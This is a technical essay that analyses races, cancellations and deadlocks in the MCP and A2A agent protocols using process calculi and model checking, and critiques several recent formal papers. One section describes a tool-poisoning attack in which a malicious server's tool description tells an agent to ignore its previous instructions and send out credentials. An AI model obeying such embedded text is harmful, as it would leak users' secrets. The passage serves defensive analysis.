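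Over HTTP, each request has its own response stream, and the client cancels the request by closing that stream. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) calls this disconnect "unambiguous". It does identify the request, but not whether the client meant to cancel it, and the server must treat any client disconnect as a cancellation, even one caused by a network failure. The July revision removed the ability to resume a broken stream, so a client that loses one must send the request again under a new ID. If the network fails just after the server charges the card, the client sends the payment again, and the server may treat it as a new payment and charge the card twice.

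### Timeouts and long-running tasks

MCP recommends a timeout for every request. When it expires, the client should cancel the request and stop waiting. In a model, the timeout can expire at any point while the client is waiting, so every timeout can start the cancellation race. A client may restart the clock whenever the server reports progress, but MCP also recommends an overall maximum, since a faulty server could otherwise report progress forever and never return a result.

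*Tasks*, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol, lets a server return a task identifier instead of a result for longer work. The client then polls for the outcome. A task is either working, waiting for input, or has ended as completed, failed or cancelled. The server must store the task before returning its identifier, so a client that polls immediately will find it.

The order of some events remains unspecified. When the client answers a question from the server, the server may acknowledge the answer before the task's visible state changes. The next poll can then return the same question, and a client that doesn't track which questions it has answered will ask the traveller twice. The server can ignore a duplicate answer because each question has a key that the server must never reuse within the task.

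Cancelling a task also produces an acknowledgement, but the server may continue, and the task may still end as completed. A client that keeps polling can find this out, which is an advantage over cancelling an ordinary request. However, the rules let the client delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. For a payment, the client should keep the records and poll until the task ends.

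Even a task's final state doesn't prove whether the payment succeeded. "Completed" includes tool calls that returned an error. "Failed" normally indicates a protocol error, but a server may also mark any task as failed once its stated lifetime has passed, and may then delete it. The card may have been charged before the server did either.

### Changes to the tool list

A client can subscribe to notifications about new or withdrawn tools. The Model Context Protocol's draft *Subscriptions* requires the server to acknowledge a subscription before sending any notifications on it. The draft does not require a notification to arrive before the client's next tool call, so an agent can call a tool that the server has just removed.

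Notifications can also get lost. According to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation for its Python SDK, the server sends each notification once and never replays it. After a broken connection, the client should subscribe again, wait for the acknowledgement and then fetch the list again. If it fetches the list first, it will miss any change made between the fetch and the start of the subscription, leaving it with an outdated list and no warning.

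The texts differ on how a server ends a subscription. The cancellation rules of July 2026 require the server to send a cancellation notification, while the draft subscription rules recommend an empty response to the original request. A client written for one text might wait for a message that a server written for the other never sends. A client is safer if it accepts either message and also treats a closed connection as the end of the subscription.

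### Questions from the server to the client

A tool sometimes needs a missing detail or the user's confirmation. Before July 2026, the server could request this from the client while the original call stayed open (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). A client that could do only one thing at a time might then deadlock, waiting for the tool's result while the server waited for the client's answer.

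Now every interaction begins with the client, as the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of message patterns puts it. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the replacement:

1. The client calls a tool.
2. The server returns its questions as the result, which ends the request. It can attach a string that records its progress.
3. The client collects the answers.
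4. The client repeats the call under a new ID, with the answers and the unchanged string.

The server no longer holds a request open while waiting for an answer, so the exchange can't produce that deadlock. But the client may never come back, so a server that reserves a room before asking its question needs a time limit on the reservation. The server may also ask again on every retry. *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Ruby kit, describes a cap of eight rounds when the kit adapts the new pattern for older clients.

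The Ruby kit runs the tool's code again on each retry. If that code charges the card and then asks about breakfast, the retry can charge the card again. Developers should put questions before any step that has an outside effect, or record which steps are already complete. The progress string does not prevent repetition by itself. The rules recommend that it include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a link to the original request, but a client could still submit it twice before it expires. If an action must happen only once, the server has to enforce this. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency (the property that repeating a call has no further effect) "is not directly enforced by MCP".

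### Why tool annotations are not guarantees

The MCP project added tool annotations in the revision of 26 March 2025. They let a server describe how its tools behave, and a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the subject lists four that bear on risk:

| Annotation | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they be destructive rather than only additive? | Yes |
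| idempotentHint | Can a client safely repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool interact with outside entities? | Yes |

Clients use tool annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation and whether to retry a failed call. But the server supplies the annotations and the protocol doesn't check them, so a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server.

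Relying on a correct annotation can also cause errors. Suppose a tool sets the date in the trip record, and its server correctly marks it as idempotent. An agent sets the date to 14 June, but the response gets lost. The traveller's agent then sets it to 21 June. The first agent repeats its call, since the annotation suggests this is safe, and the date goes back to 14 June. The repeat would have been harmless if no other agent had changed the date between the two calls.

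Annotations also matter for model building. If two tools are read-only, swapping two adjacent calls to them leaves the system in the same state, so a checker can skip one of the orders. But if one of the tools actually writes, the checker may skip the order that contains the fault. For an unverified server, the model should use the cautious defaults in the table.

### A2A task states and late updates

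The table combines the definitions of A2A's task states in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* with the task lifecycle that madbomber documents for a third-party A2A library:

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | Working |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Any state below |
| Input required | The agent is waiting for the user | Working, after a new message |
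| Authorisation required | The agent is waiting for credentials | Working, after a new message |
| Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | The task has ended | None |

The library's diagram does not show a task going straight from submitted to rejected or canceled. An agent could plausibly refuse a task before starting it, or a caller could withdraw it, so it is safer for a model to include both transitions.

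In A2A too, a caller can send a cancellation while the finished result is on its way. In madbomber's library, trying to cancel a finished task produces an error, so the caller learns that the task has already ended and can look up how. An MCP client that cancels an ordinary request gets no such answer. But an A2A caller can't see which tools the other agent used, so a "canceled" status doesn't prove that the agent paid for nothing before it stopped.

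A caller can follow a task through a stream of updates. If the stream breaks, the caller resubscribes and continues from the task's current state, according to the documentation of a2a-rs, another third-party library. The caller may therefore miss intermediate states. A task that went from working to input required and back during the interruption will appear to have been working throughout. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* notes that in version 0.3 of A2A, whether the caller received the missed updates depended on the implementation.

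The task may also finish while the caller is reconnecting. In the interface described in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, subscribing to a finished task returns an error. A caller that mistakes this error for a task failure may delegate the same booking again. It should instead request the task's stored state.

A2A version 1.0 supports several simultaneous subscriptions to one task, so a caller may receive the same update twice, or an old update on a slow stream after a newer one on a fast stream. The caller can avoid errors from this by never changing a final state once it has recorded one. A late "working" after "completed" then has no effect, and neither does a repeated "completed". A repeated "input required" is harder to interpret, because it could be a copy or a new question. Google Cloud's definition of a task's status includes the time the agent recorded it. If two updates have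 the same time and content, the caller can treat the second as a copy.

### Making the specifications checkable

Both projects publish official machine-readable definitions. MCP's authoritative definition of messages is a TypeScript schema, from which the project generates a JSON Schema version. A2A's is a2a.proto, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (DRAFT v1.0)* describes as the only authoritative definition of data objects and messages. These files define the form of each message, so they can be used to reject a request that has no ID, but not to determine whether an earlier request with the same ID is still in progress. To check rules about order, somebody has to build a behavioural model from the specification's prose, as researchers have done for MCP with a process calculus.

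The Tasks extension provides some of these rules by defining tasks as state machines and specifying what the server must return in each state. But it still gives the error code for a missing client capability as -32003, which the core protocol changed to -32021 in July. A client that recognises only one of these codes will mishandle the other.

Conformance tests check whether an implementation follows a specification. In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol project set up tiers for its software kits, with requirements for features and maintenance. It has since reported on its blog that version 1.0 of the Ruby kit passed 100% of the conformance tests. A perfect score is good evidence that a kit handles the tested exchanges correctly. It is weaker evidence about races, because a test that sends a cancellation and waits for the server to stop never makes the cancellation cross a result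 in transit.

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol with more explicit rules about state, for agents that belong to different people or organisations and work on the same data. The A2A Protocol project describes its standard as one for independent systems, possibly from different vendors, so the researchers overstate the difference when they argue that A2A assumes a single owner for all the agents. MPAC's clearer addition is a set of rules for conflicts over shared data.

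Before an MPAC agent changes anything, it normally announces its intent and the resources that the change will affect. A coordinator compares the announcements and reports overlaps. When an agent submits a change, it includes a fingerprint of the data it started from, and the coordinator rejects the change if the data has changed since then. In one demonstration, the coordinator rejected a coding agent's edit because another agent had already changed the same files. The coding agent then fetched the new versions and redid its work.

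The specification defines 21 message types and three state machines, for intents, operations and conflicts, with tables of permitted transitions. Qian and colleagues built separate implementations in Python and TypeScript and wrote 223 tests, including 66 for attempts to get around the rules. They also had the two implementations exchange 14 messages and found no difference in format. They call this the strongest practical evidence that the specification is complete and unambiguous, but 14 messages can cover only a small fraction of the possible message orders.

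They also report that three agents reviewed a code change in 27 seconds with MPAC and in 132 seconds without it. This was a single run, and the agents without MPAC worked one after another, so much of the gain came from working in parallel. A comparison with agents that work in parallel without MPAC would show how much the protocol itself contributes.

The state machines affect each other. For example, withdrawing an intent causes the coordinator to reject the pending operations that depend on it. The researchers expect hidden faults in these interactions, and early versions of the specification contained some that took several rounds of review to find. The rules as the paper describes them still seem to allow a fault that resembles the cancellation race. In the stricter of MPAC's two modes, the coordinator authorises a change, and the agent makes it and then reports it. If an unresolved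 conflict freezes the affected data between the authorisation and the report, the coordinator rejects the report, although the agent has already made the change.

Qian and colleagues have not formally verified the protocol, and they say the next step is to model its three state machines in TLA+. Each machine has six states, so one intent, one operation and one conflict can be in at most 6³ = 216 combinations of states. Two intents, two operations and one conflict can be in at most 6⁵ = 7,776. Messages in transit would multiply these numbers, but a model checker could still explore small cases completely.

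## Writing a tool protocol as a process calculus model

Tables of permitted transitions, such as MPAC's, describe one participant or one object at a time. To find out what the participants can do together, we have to match the steps of one with the steps of another. A process calculus has exact rules for doing this.

### One payment and its approval

Suppose the hotel agent asks the payment tool to pay for booking b17, and the tool must get the traveller's approval before it charges the card. The model needs this notation:

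- `0` is a process that has finished.
- `a!⟨v⟩.P` sends the value *v* on channel *a* and then continues as *P*.
- `a?(x).P` receives a value *x* on channel *a* and then continues as *P*.
- `P + Q` is a choice. The process takes a step of *P* or a step of *Q* and drops the other.
- `P | Q` runs *P* and *Q* in parallel.
- `(ν a) P` restricts channel *a* to *P*, so no process outside *P* can use it.
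- `τ` is a silent step, which an outside observer cannot see.

Channels such as `yes` carry only a signal, so they need no value. The payment then looks like this:

```
Agent     = pay!⟨b17⟩.( receipt?(r).0 + refused?.0 )
Tool      = pay?(x).ask!⟨x⟩.( yes?.charge!⟨x⟩.receipt!⟨x⟩.0
                              + no?.refused!.0 )
Traveller = ask?(x).( yes!.0 + no!.0 )
System    = (ν pay, receipt, refused)
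            ( Agent | (ν ask, yes, no)( Tool | Traveller ) )
```

The channel `charge` has no restriction because the card company is outside the system.

Three rules produce most of the transitions. If *P* can take a step, then `P | Q` can take the same step while *Q* stays unchanged. If *P* can send a value on a channel and *Q* can receive on it, then `P | Q` can do both as one silent step. `(ν a) P` can take any step of *P* except an unmatched send or receive on *a*.

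At the start, the agent can send b17 on `pay` and the tool can receive it, so the two together can take a silent step. The restriction on `pay` prevents the agent from sending to anyone else. The traveller can only receive on `ask`, where nobody is sending yet. The system therefore has exactly one first step. Applying the rules again to each new state gives the whole transition system:

| State | Step | Next state |
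|---|---|---|
| Start | τ (on `pay`) | Requested |
| Requested | τ (on `ask`) | Asked |
| Asked | τ (on `yes`) | Approved |
| Asked | τ (on `no`) | Refused |
| Approved | `charge!⟨b17⟩` | Charged |
| Charged | τ (on `receipt`) | Finished |
| Refused | τ (on `refused`) | Finished |

The system has seven states and two complete runs. The charge is the only step an outsider can see, and the system can reach it only through Approved.

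The inner restriction gives a stronger result. It keeps the agent outside the scope of `yes`, so the agent can't approve its own payment. This holds for any process in the agent's place, and therefore for anything the language model generates, as long as the real software also keeps the approval channel out of the model's reach.

That condition needs care under the current MCP rules because the traveller's answer now reaches the tool through the client. A model should therefore represent the language model and the client as separate processes and give only the client the approval channel. The model also needs a branch without approval, because the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) only recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls.

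### Many callers and private replies

The tool above handles one payment and stops. Replication, written `!P`, provides as many copies of *P* as the system needs, so a tool that begins `!pay?(x)` can serve any number of calls. (The exclamation mark stands before a process here, and after a channel name when it means "send".)

If there are two hotel agents, however, both wait on the same `receipt` channel. The rules let either agent receive any receipt, so one can get the other's result, much as clients did in the faulty versions of MCP's TypeScript SDK.

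The π-calculus offers a remedy. As *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) explains, it extends Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems by letting processes send each other the names of channels. Milner and his co-authors introduced it in 1992. An agent can create a new channel *k* for each call and send it along with the request. Leaving out the approval, this gives:

```
Agent = (ν k)( pay!⟨b17, k⟩.k?(r).0 )
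Tool  = !pay?(x, c).charge!⟨x⟩.c!⟨x⟩.0
```

Only this agent and the copy of the tool that handles its request have *k*, so the receipt can't reach the wrong agent. MCP uses request IDs for this purpose, but an ID is an ordinary value that two clients can both use. A model with private reply channels therefore assumes that the implementation never mixes up two calls. Modeling the IDs as ordinary values makes it possible to check that assumption.

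### Strong and weak bisimulation

One reason to write a protocol this way is to compare it with another. It may seem enough to check that two processes allow the same sequences of steps, but consider two versions of the approval:

```
Late  = pay?.( yes?.charge!.0 + no?.0 )
Early = pay?.yes?.charge!.0 + pay?.no?.0
```

`Early` and `Late` both allow the sequences pay–yes–charge and pay–no. But `Early` fixes which answer it will accept when it receives the payment request. If it can only accept `yes` and the traveller answers `no`, neither can continue. `Late` accepts either answer, which avoids the deadlock.

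Bisimulation detects the difference because it compares the states reached after each step. *On Generalized Performance Evaluation and Generalized Controller Synthesis* (2026) gives the standard definition. A symmetric relation *R* between processes is a strong bisimulation if, whenever (*P*, *Q*) is in *R* and *P* can take a step labelled *a* to *P′*, *Q* can also take a step labelled *a* to some *Q′* with (*P′*, *Q′*) in *R*. Two processes are strongly bisimilar if some strong bisimulation relates them. `Late` and `Early` are not strongly bisimilar, because after `pay`, `Late` accepts two answers and `Early` accepts only one.

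*Dynamic Logic with Parallel Operator for Verifying Communication Protocols* (2026) uses the expansion law to rewrite a parallel composition as a choice among all its possible first steps. For example, `a!.0 | b!.0` is strongly bisimilar to `a!.b!.0 + b!.a!.0`, which lists the two possible interleavings.

Strong bisimulation counts silent steps like any others, so it separates a tool that validates its input internally from one that doesn't. Weak bisimulation ignores such differences. If *P* takes a silent step, *Q* may match it with any number of silent steps, including none. If *P* takes a visible step, *Q* must take the same visible step but may take silent steps before and after it. Here are two tools that differ only in validation:

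```
Direct    = call?(x).result!⟨x⟩.0
Validated = call?(x).τ.result!⟨x⟩.0
```

After the call, `Direct` can send its result immediately, while `Validated` must first take a silent step. The two processes are weakly but not strongly bisimilar.

Weak bisimilarity doesn't always justify swapping one part for another. The processes `result!.0` and `τ.result!.0` are weakly bisimilar, but they behave differently if a developer offers cancellation as an alternative:

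```
result!.0 + cancel?.0
τ.result!.0 + cancel?.0
```

The upper process accepts a cancellation until it sends its result. The lower process can silently move to a state where it no longer accepts a cancellation. A caller that relies on being able to cancel until the result arrives would notice the difference.

### Schlapbach's model of MCP

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) uses the π-calculus to compare MCP with Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), a research framework that Google introduced in 2019. Earlier dialogue systems needed retraining for each new service. In SGD, a model reads a description of the service, called a schema, during the conversation, so it can use services that were not in its training data. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) reports that the accompanying dataset has over 20,000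 conversations in 20 domains.

An SGD schema describes intents, the things a user may want to do, and slots, the details the system collects. For a hotel booking, the city and date might be required slots and the room type an optional one. A flag called `is_transactional` marks intents that make a permanent change, such as a purchase.

In Schlapbach's rules for SGD, invoking an intent leads directly to execution if every required slot has a value, and otherwise to an error that lists the missing slots. In the rules for MCP, the call leads to a validation state. From there, a silent step leads to execution if the arguments conform to the tool's input schema, or to an error if they don't.

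The mapping Φ translates SGD into MCP. It turns each intent into a tool with the same name and description, and its slots into fields of the tool's input schema. The main theorem is that every SGD process is strongly bisimilar to its translation.

Schlapbach then tries to translate MCP back into SGD and finds that the translation loses information. He lists four gaps in MCP: what a description means for each slot, whether a call makes a permanent change, how to recover from an error, and which tools depend on which others.

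### Testing the main theorem

The theorem fails for a valid call, the most ordinary case. After the invocation, the SGD process is already executing, while the MCP process is still validating and can only take a silent step. This is the difference between `Direct` and `Validated`, so the two processes can be weakly bisimilar at best.

An invalid value breaks the weak version too. Suppose the room type is a required slot that allows only "single" and "double", and the agent asks for "penthouse". The SGD rule requires only that the slot have a value, so the booking goes ahead. The MCP rule requires the value to match the input schema, so the call returns an error. The two sides still differ when silent steps are ignored, because only one side books a room.

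In this case the MCP side of the model matches the specification. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs. It lists an out-of-range value as an error that the tool should report in its result, so that the language model can correct the call. The simplest repair would be to add the same check to the SGD rule.

Another mismatch is that, under the printed rules, a refused approval blocks execution on the SGD side but not on the MCP side. The theorem also conflicts with the claim about lost information, because Φ translates two intents that differ only in the `is_transactional` flag into the same tool. If each intent were bisimilar to that tool, the two intents would be bisimilar to each other, and the flag would not affect behaviour. The theorem is therefore false if the flag affects behaviour, and losing the flag is a behavioural gap only if it does.

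The translation is also incomplete. Φ is not defined for slots or for the step that collects a slot's value. It translates an executing intent into a tool call for which the paper gives no transition rule, so the MCP process can do nothing further.

These faults don't show that SGD and MCP are very different. A theorem about a single call that needs no approval looks provable with weak bisimulation, value checks on both sides and the missing rule, but it would be much narrower than the published one.

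### The proposed extension, MCP+

To close the gaps, Schlapbach proposes MCP+, which adds five pieces of information to each tool: its side effects ("read", "write", "delete" or "none"), whether it needs approval, its possible errors with a recovery strategy for each, a short summary, and its dependencies on other tools. He claims that MCP+ and SGD are fully equivalent, so translating a tool into an intent and back leaves it unchanged.

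A tool that deletes files is a counterexample to the equivalence theorem. Its side effect is "delete", so the translation gives it a transactional intent. Translating that intent back gives a tool whose side effect is "write". The translation also drops recovery strategies and dependencies, because an intent in Schlapbach's grammar has only a name, a description, two lists of slots and the transactional flag. Two tools that differ only in how they recover from an error therefore become the same intent. Schlapbach observes in his companion paper that neither framework uses failure modes or relationships between tools. MCP+ can express more than SGD, which may be useful but makes the theorem false.

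Schlapbach also claims that the five additions are the minimum needed for equivalence, but he concedes in his proof that equivalence holds without the summaries, which only save tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Summaries must be at most a tenth as long as the full description, but his example has a 6-token summary for a 38-token description, or about 16%.

MCP has had the annotations `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` since March 2025, so the claim that it has no machine-readable marking for side effects is too strong. Schlapbach cites the November 2025 revision, which includes them, and Φ could have used them to preserve the transactional flag. It would be fair to make the narrower criticism that the annotations are only hints and don't oblige a client to get approval. The July 2026 revision lets servers request approval themselves. In the MCP project's release announcement,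 the database company Supabase says it wants its tools to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting.

For dependencies, Schlapbach gives a process encoding meant to ensure that one tool runs before another. Without the details of the data, it reads:

```
A = executeA?(p).resultA!⟨id⟩.0
B = requires?(id).executeB?(p).resultB!⟨data⟩.0
```

*B* should wait for *A*'s result, but *A* sends it on `resultA` while *B* listens on `requires`. Unless another process forwards the message, *B* never starts. The theorem that *A* always executes before *B* is then true only because *B* never executes. Using the same channel name in both processes would fix the mismatch.

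The encoding of a tool with several possible errors contains a similar slip. It joins the success message and the error messages with `|`, so as written, the tool reports success and every error on each call. Schlapbach evidently means `+`, and his approval process needs the same correction.

Such slips are easy to make and hard to see in a long model. Schlapbach reports working with a system of more than ten agents and more than 1,000 dependencies between tools. It helps to check that each important action can happen at all before proving anything about when it happens.

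### Typing tool descriptions as inert text

In a tool-poisoning attack, a malicious server hides instructions in a tool's description. Schlapbach gives the example of a harmless-sounding search tool whose description includes instructions for the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send out credentials. According to his theorem, no tool can inject instructions into an agent's reasoning if tool descriptions are typed as inert data.

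The proof uses two types, text and code. An agent may display text and execute code, but a type checker rejects any attempt to execute text. Since a description is text, the agent can only display it.

This proves that the agent will not run the description as a program, but a poisoned description can still influence the agent's next tool call, because displaying it to a language model puts it in the model's context. If the agent then calls one tool to read a credentials file and another to send an email, it breaks no typing rule, since each call is legitimate code with arguments of the right type. A separate theorem in the paper shows that secret keys stay inside a server, but it doesn't rule out an agent misusing a tool it is allowed to call.

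Tool descriptions can't be inert in the sense the theorem needs, because their purpose is to influence the model. For example, the Model Context Protocol project advises servers to use the description of a tool that creates stored data to state how long they keep that data, so that the model can take this into account. The project also acknowledges, in its post on tool annotations, that language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded in content.

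Schlapbach concedes that the result assumes the server fully controls its descriptions, and he suggests that future work track the flow of information from untrusted text. But this concession doesn't cover his own example, in which the server is the attacker.

A more useful model treats the agent's next call as a free choice among all its tools, which includes any call a poisoned tool description could cause. If one tool can read credentials and another can send them out, a model checker will find a run that does both, and the developer can remove or restrict one of the tools.

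### What the model leaves out

Schlapbach models one agent and one server. The wrong booking in the travel example occurs only if a second agent changes the date, so this model can't represent it. The model also doesn't allow a server to change its tools while the system runs. Its connection rule describes the handshake that MCP removed in July 2026, so a model of the current protocol would omit that rule.

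Schlapbach's proofs are on paper, and Schlapbach names machine-checked versions as the most direct next step. These would probably have exposed several of the faults above, since a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof) rejects a proof with a missing case. *Encoding call-by-push-value in the pi-calculus* (2025) describes such work for weak bisimulation. Most of the effort went into proving that particular transitions were impossible, which proofs by hand usually treat as obvious. The mistake about strong bisimulation in Schlapbach's theorem involves such a transition, since a process in the validation state can't produce a result immediately.

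Åman Pohjola describes psi-calculi, a family of process calculi. Machine-checked proofs have established the standard laws of bisimulation for every member of the family. A protocol model that fits the family inherits those laws, but its author still has to prove any claims about the protocol itself.

### μACP, a calculus with partial machine checking

Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *µACP*, used machine checking for part of their work. Their calculus is for agents on small devices, such as sensors with less than 100 KB of memory, rather than for language models. Each message has a fixed-length header, a verb, a list of options and a payload. There are four verbs:

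| Verb | Use |
|---|---|
| PING | Find out whether another agent is reachable |
| TELL | Give another agent information |
| ASK | Request information or an action |
| OBSERVE | Follow events on a topic |

In the travel system, the hotel agent would ASK the payment tool to pay, and the tool would TELL the agent when the payment was complete.

Every send and receive uses up some of an agent's memory, bandwidth, processor time and energy. An agent can take a step only if it has enough of these resources, so they never fall below zero. This is a safety property, and it still holds when an agent has run out and stopped replying, even though its partner may still be waiting.

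μACP's published grammar defines messages but has no operators for choice, parallel composition or restriction, so μACP is a calculus in a looser sense than the π-calculus. The printed rule for receiving a message requires a stable channel and enough resources, but it doesn't require that anyone sent the message, so the model needs a separate assumption that channels never create messages.

Mallick and Chebolu argue that the four verbs can express any finite-state protocol written in FIPA-ACL, an older agent language with more than 20 message types, as long as the nesting of conversations is limited. They claim in one theorem that the translation is observationally equivalent to the original, but they prove only that μACP can reproduce every sequence of visible messages. The translation might allow other sequences, including unsafe ones. Even if the sequences match exactly, the translation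 could deadlock where the original doesn't, as `Late` and `Early` show. They also claim that a protocol with *k* states needs at most *k* messages. This fails if the protocol has a loop, since two agents can exchange a hundred offers while alternating between two states.

The machine checks covered other parts of the work:

| Program | What it checked | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| TLC (model checker) | Resources never fall below zero; headers have 64 bits; each message uses one of the four verbs; messages to working agents eventually arrive | 3 to 7 agents, with lost and duplicated messages; payloads abstracted away |
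| Coq (proof assistant) | Resources never fall below zero; agents never agree on two different values, even if some crash | The resource model and the encoding of an agreement protocol |

TLC explored between one and ten million states, found no violation and finished each run in under 100 seconds. The check for eventual delivery assumes that the network becomes reliable at some point. Mallick and Chebolu fitted a formula to the number of states, which gives about 3.2 million for seven agents and would give about 6.6 billion for twenty. They simulated up to 10,000 agents, but a simulation follows only some of the possible runs.

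Abstracting payloads keeps the model small, but it removes the content of every message. A check of this kind could show that a booking request arrives, but not that it contains the right date. Neither program checked the translation from FIPA-ACL. Mallick and Chebolu describe the state counts as consistent with that theorem, but a manageable number of states doesn't show that two protocols allow the same messages.

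In their preprint, Mallick and Chebolu state that Coq checked every lemma with no steps left unproved. This is stronger evidence than a proof on paper, but only under the proof's assumptions. The agreement proof assumes that agents may crash or fail to send messages, but never send false or contradictory ones. It therefore doesn't cover a language-model agent that tells one partner the trip is on 14 June and another that it is on 21 June.

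## Finding deadlocks with a model checker

For two agents and two locks, a model checker's search is small enough to do on paper.

### The travel example by hand

Suppose the trip record and the payment tool each have a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. The flight agent locks the record, then the payment tool, and then releases both in one step. The hotel agent locks the payment tool first and the record second, and then releases both. Each agent has four possible positions (not started, holding one lock, holding both, finished), so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Three of these are impossible because both agents would hold the same lock. The system can reach the other 13:

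| Flight agent (down), hotel agent (across) | Not started | Holds payment tool | Holds both | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Holds record | 5 | 6 (deadlock) | – | 7 |
| Holds both | 8 | – | – | 9 |
| Finished | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 (complete) |

A step by the flight agent moves the system down one row, and a step by the hotel agent moves it one column to the right. An agent has to wait if its next step would lead to a dash. In state 6, both agents have to wait, so neither can ever move again. State 13 also has no next step, but the work is complete there.

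The system has only four runs. Two of them, 1–5–6 and 1–2–6, deadlock after two steps. In the other two, one agent finishes before the other starts. A test in which one agent always gets a head start would therefore never show the fault.

Now suppose both agents have to lock the record first:

| Flight agent (down), hotel agent (across) | Not started | Holds record | Holds both | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
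| Not started | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Holds record | 5 | – | – | 6 |
| Holds both | 7 | – | – | 8 |
| Finished | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 (complete) |

The combination that caused the deadlock is now impossible because it would require both agents to hold the record at once. Each of the 12 remaining states except the last has a next step, so the system always finishes if the agents keep taking steps.

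Locking a record makes other agents wait for it. If the flight agent holds the record while it generates text for 20 seconds, the hotel agent can't use the record during that time. Lyu and colleagues consider locks that an agent would hold through minutes of inference unworkable in their system. An agent can generate first and lock only for the final check and write, but the data it read may be out of date by then.

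### The four conditions for deadlock

In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani listed four conditions that all hold in a deadlock. They also described three ways to prevent deadlock, each denying a different condition, and credited them to Havender.

| Condition | In the travel example | How to deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one agent can hold the record | Impossible for data that agents change in place |
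| Hold and wait | The flight agent keeps the record while it waits for the payment tool | Agents request everything they need at once |
| No preemption | Nobody can take the record from the flight agent | An agent that can't get its second lock releases the first |
| Circular wait | Each agent waits for a lock that the other holds | All agents take locks in the same order |

The common lock order removes the circular wait and leaves the other three deadlock conditions in place. This works for any number of agents. In a circle of waiting agents, each would hold a lock that comes earlier in the order than the one it wants, which the next agent holds. The first agent's lock would then have to come later in the order than itself, which is impossible.

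The other two remedies suit language-model agents less well. An agent that requests everything at once may keep the payment tool idle while it compares flights. An agent that gives up its first lock may have to repeat a compute-intensive generation step, and two agents that keep giving up and retrying can end in a livelock. A lock order can also cause problems for an agent that chooses its tools as it goes. The agent may discover that it needs the record only after it has locked the payment tool, and then has to release the tool and start again in the right order.

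A course text from the University of Virginia describes the four conditions as necessary but not sufficient for deadlock. It defines circular wait as a possibility that the design allows, and by that definition all four conditions already hold in state 1, where nothing is stuck. Coffman and colleagues use the term for an actual circle of waiting agents at a given moment. Such a circle is always a deadlock if there is only one of each resource, but with several interchangeable payment tools, another agent may release one and break the circle.

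### Language models as dining philosophers

Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem extends the same deadlock to more participants. Philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they all wait for the one on their right.

In DPBench, a benchmark published in 2026, every philosopher is a copy of the same language model. At each step, a philosopher can grab a fork, release what it holds, or wait. When five philosophers acted at the same time and could not communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Philosophers that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13%. Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 episodes, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and random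 choice could be chance, but the other models' differences from random choice are too large for that. Copies of one model that have the same instructions and see the same situation tend to make the same choice at the same moment, so they can all end up holding one fork and waiting for another.

DPBench uses "deadlock" loosely. It counts an episode as deadlocked if nobody makes progress for a set time, even though some process can always take a step, because a philosopher can always release a fork. When the philosophers acted one after another, Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60% of episodes and Grok 4.1 in 25%, while the other three models and the random player never did. In the stuck Claude episodes, philosophers alternated between waiting and grabbing at forks that others held. This is closer to a livelock, and a model checker that looked only for states without a next step would not report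 it.

The researchers then varied the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five philosophers acting at once:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per time step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of discussion before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of discussion | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of discussion | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| Prompt with the rules but no goal | 100% | 0.00 |
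| Prompt to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with a fixed order for grabbing forks | 0% | 0.73 |

In the last condition, even-numbered philosophers pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so they can't all hold the fork on the same side. This paragraph of instructions led to the most meals and needed no extra model calls. Three rounds of discussion multiplied the calls by four or five. One round of discussion didn't help, probably because the philosophers all announce their plans at the same time and can't adjust to each other's. For Llama 4 Maverick, the deadlock rate rose from 77% to 93%, though that difference is within the margin of error.

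With ten philosophers instead of five, the deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% for Gemini and from 77% to 17% for Llama. Deadlock requires every philosopher to hold one fork while waiting for another, so a single philosopher who gets two forks prevents it. This is a poor reason to add agents, because the fault remains and testers are more likely to miss it when it appears less often.

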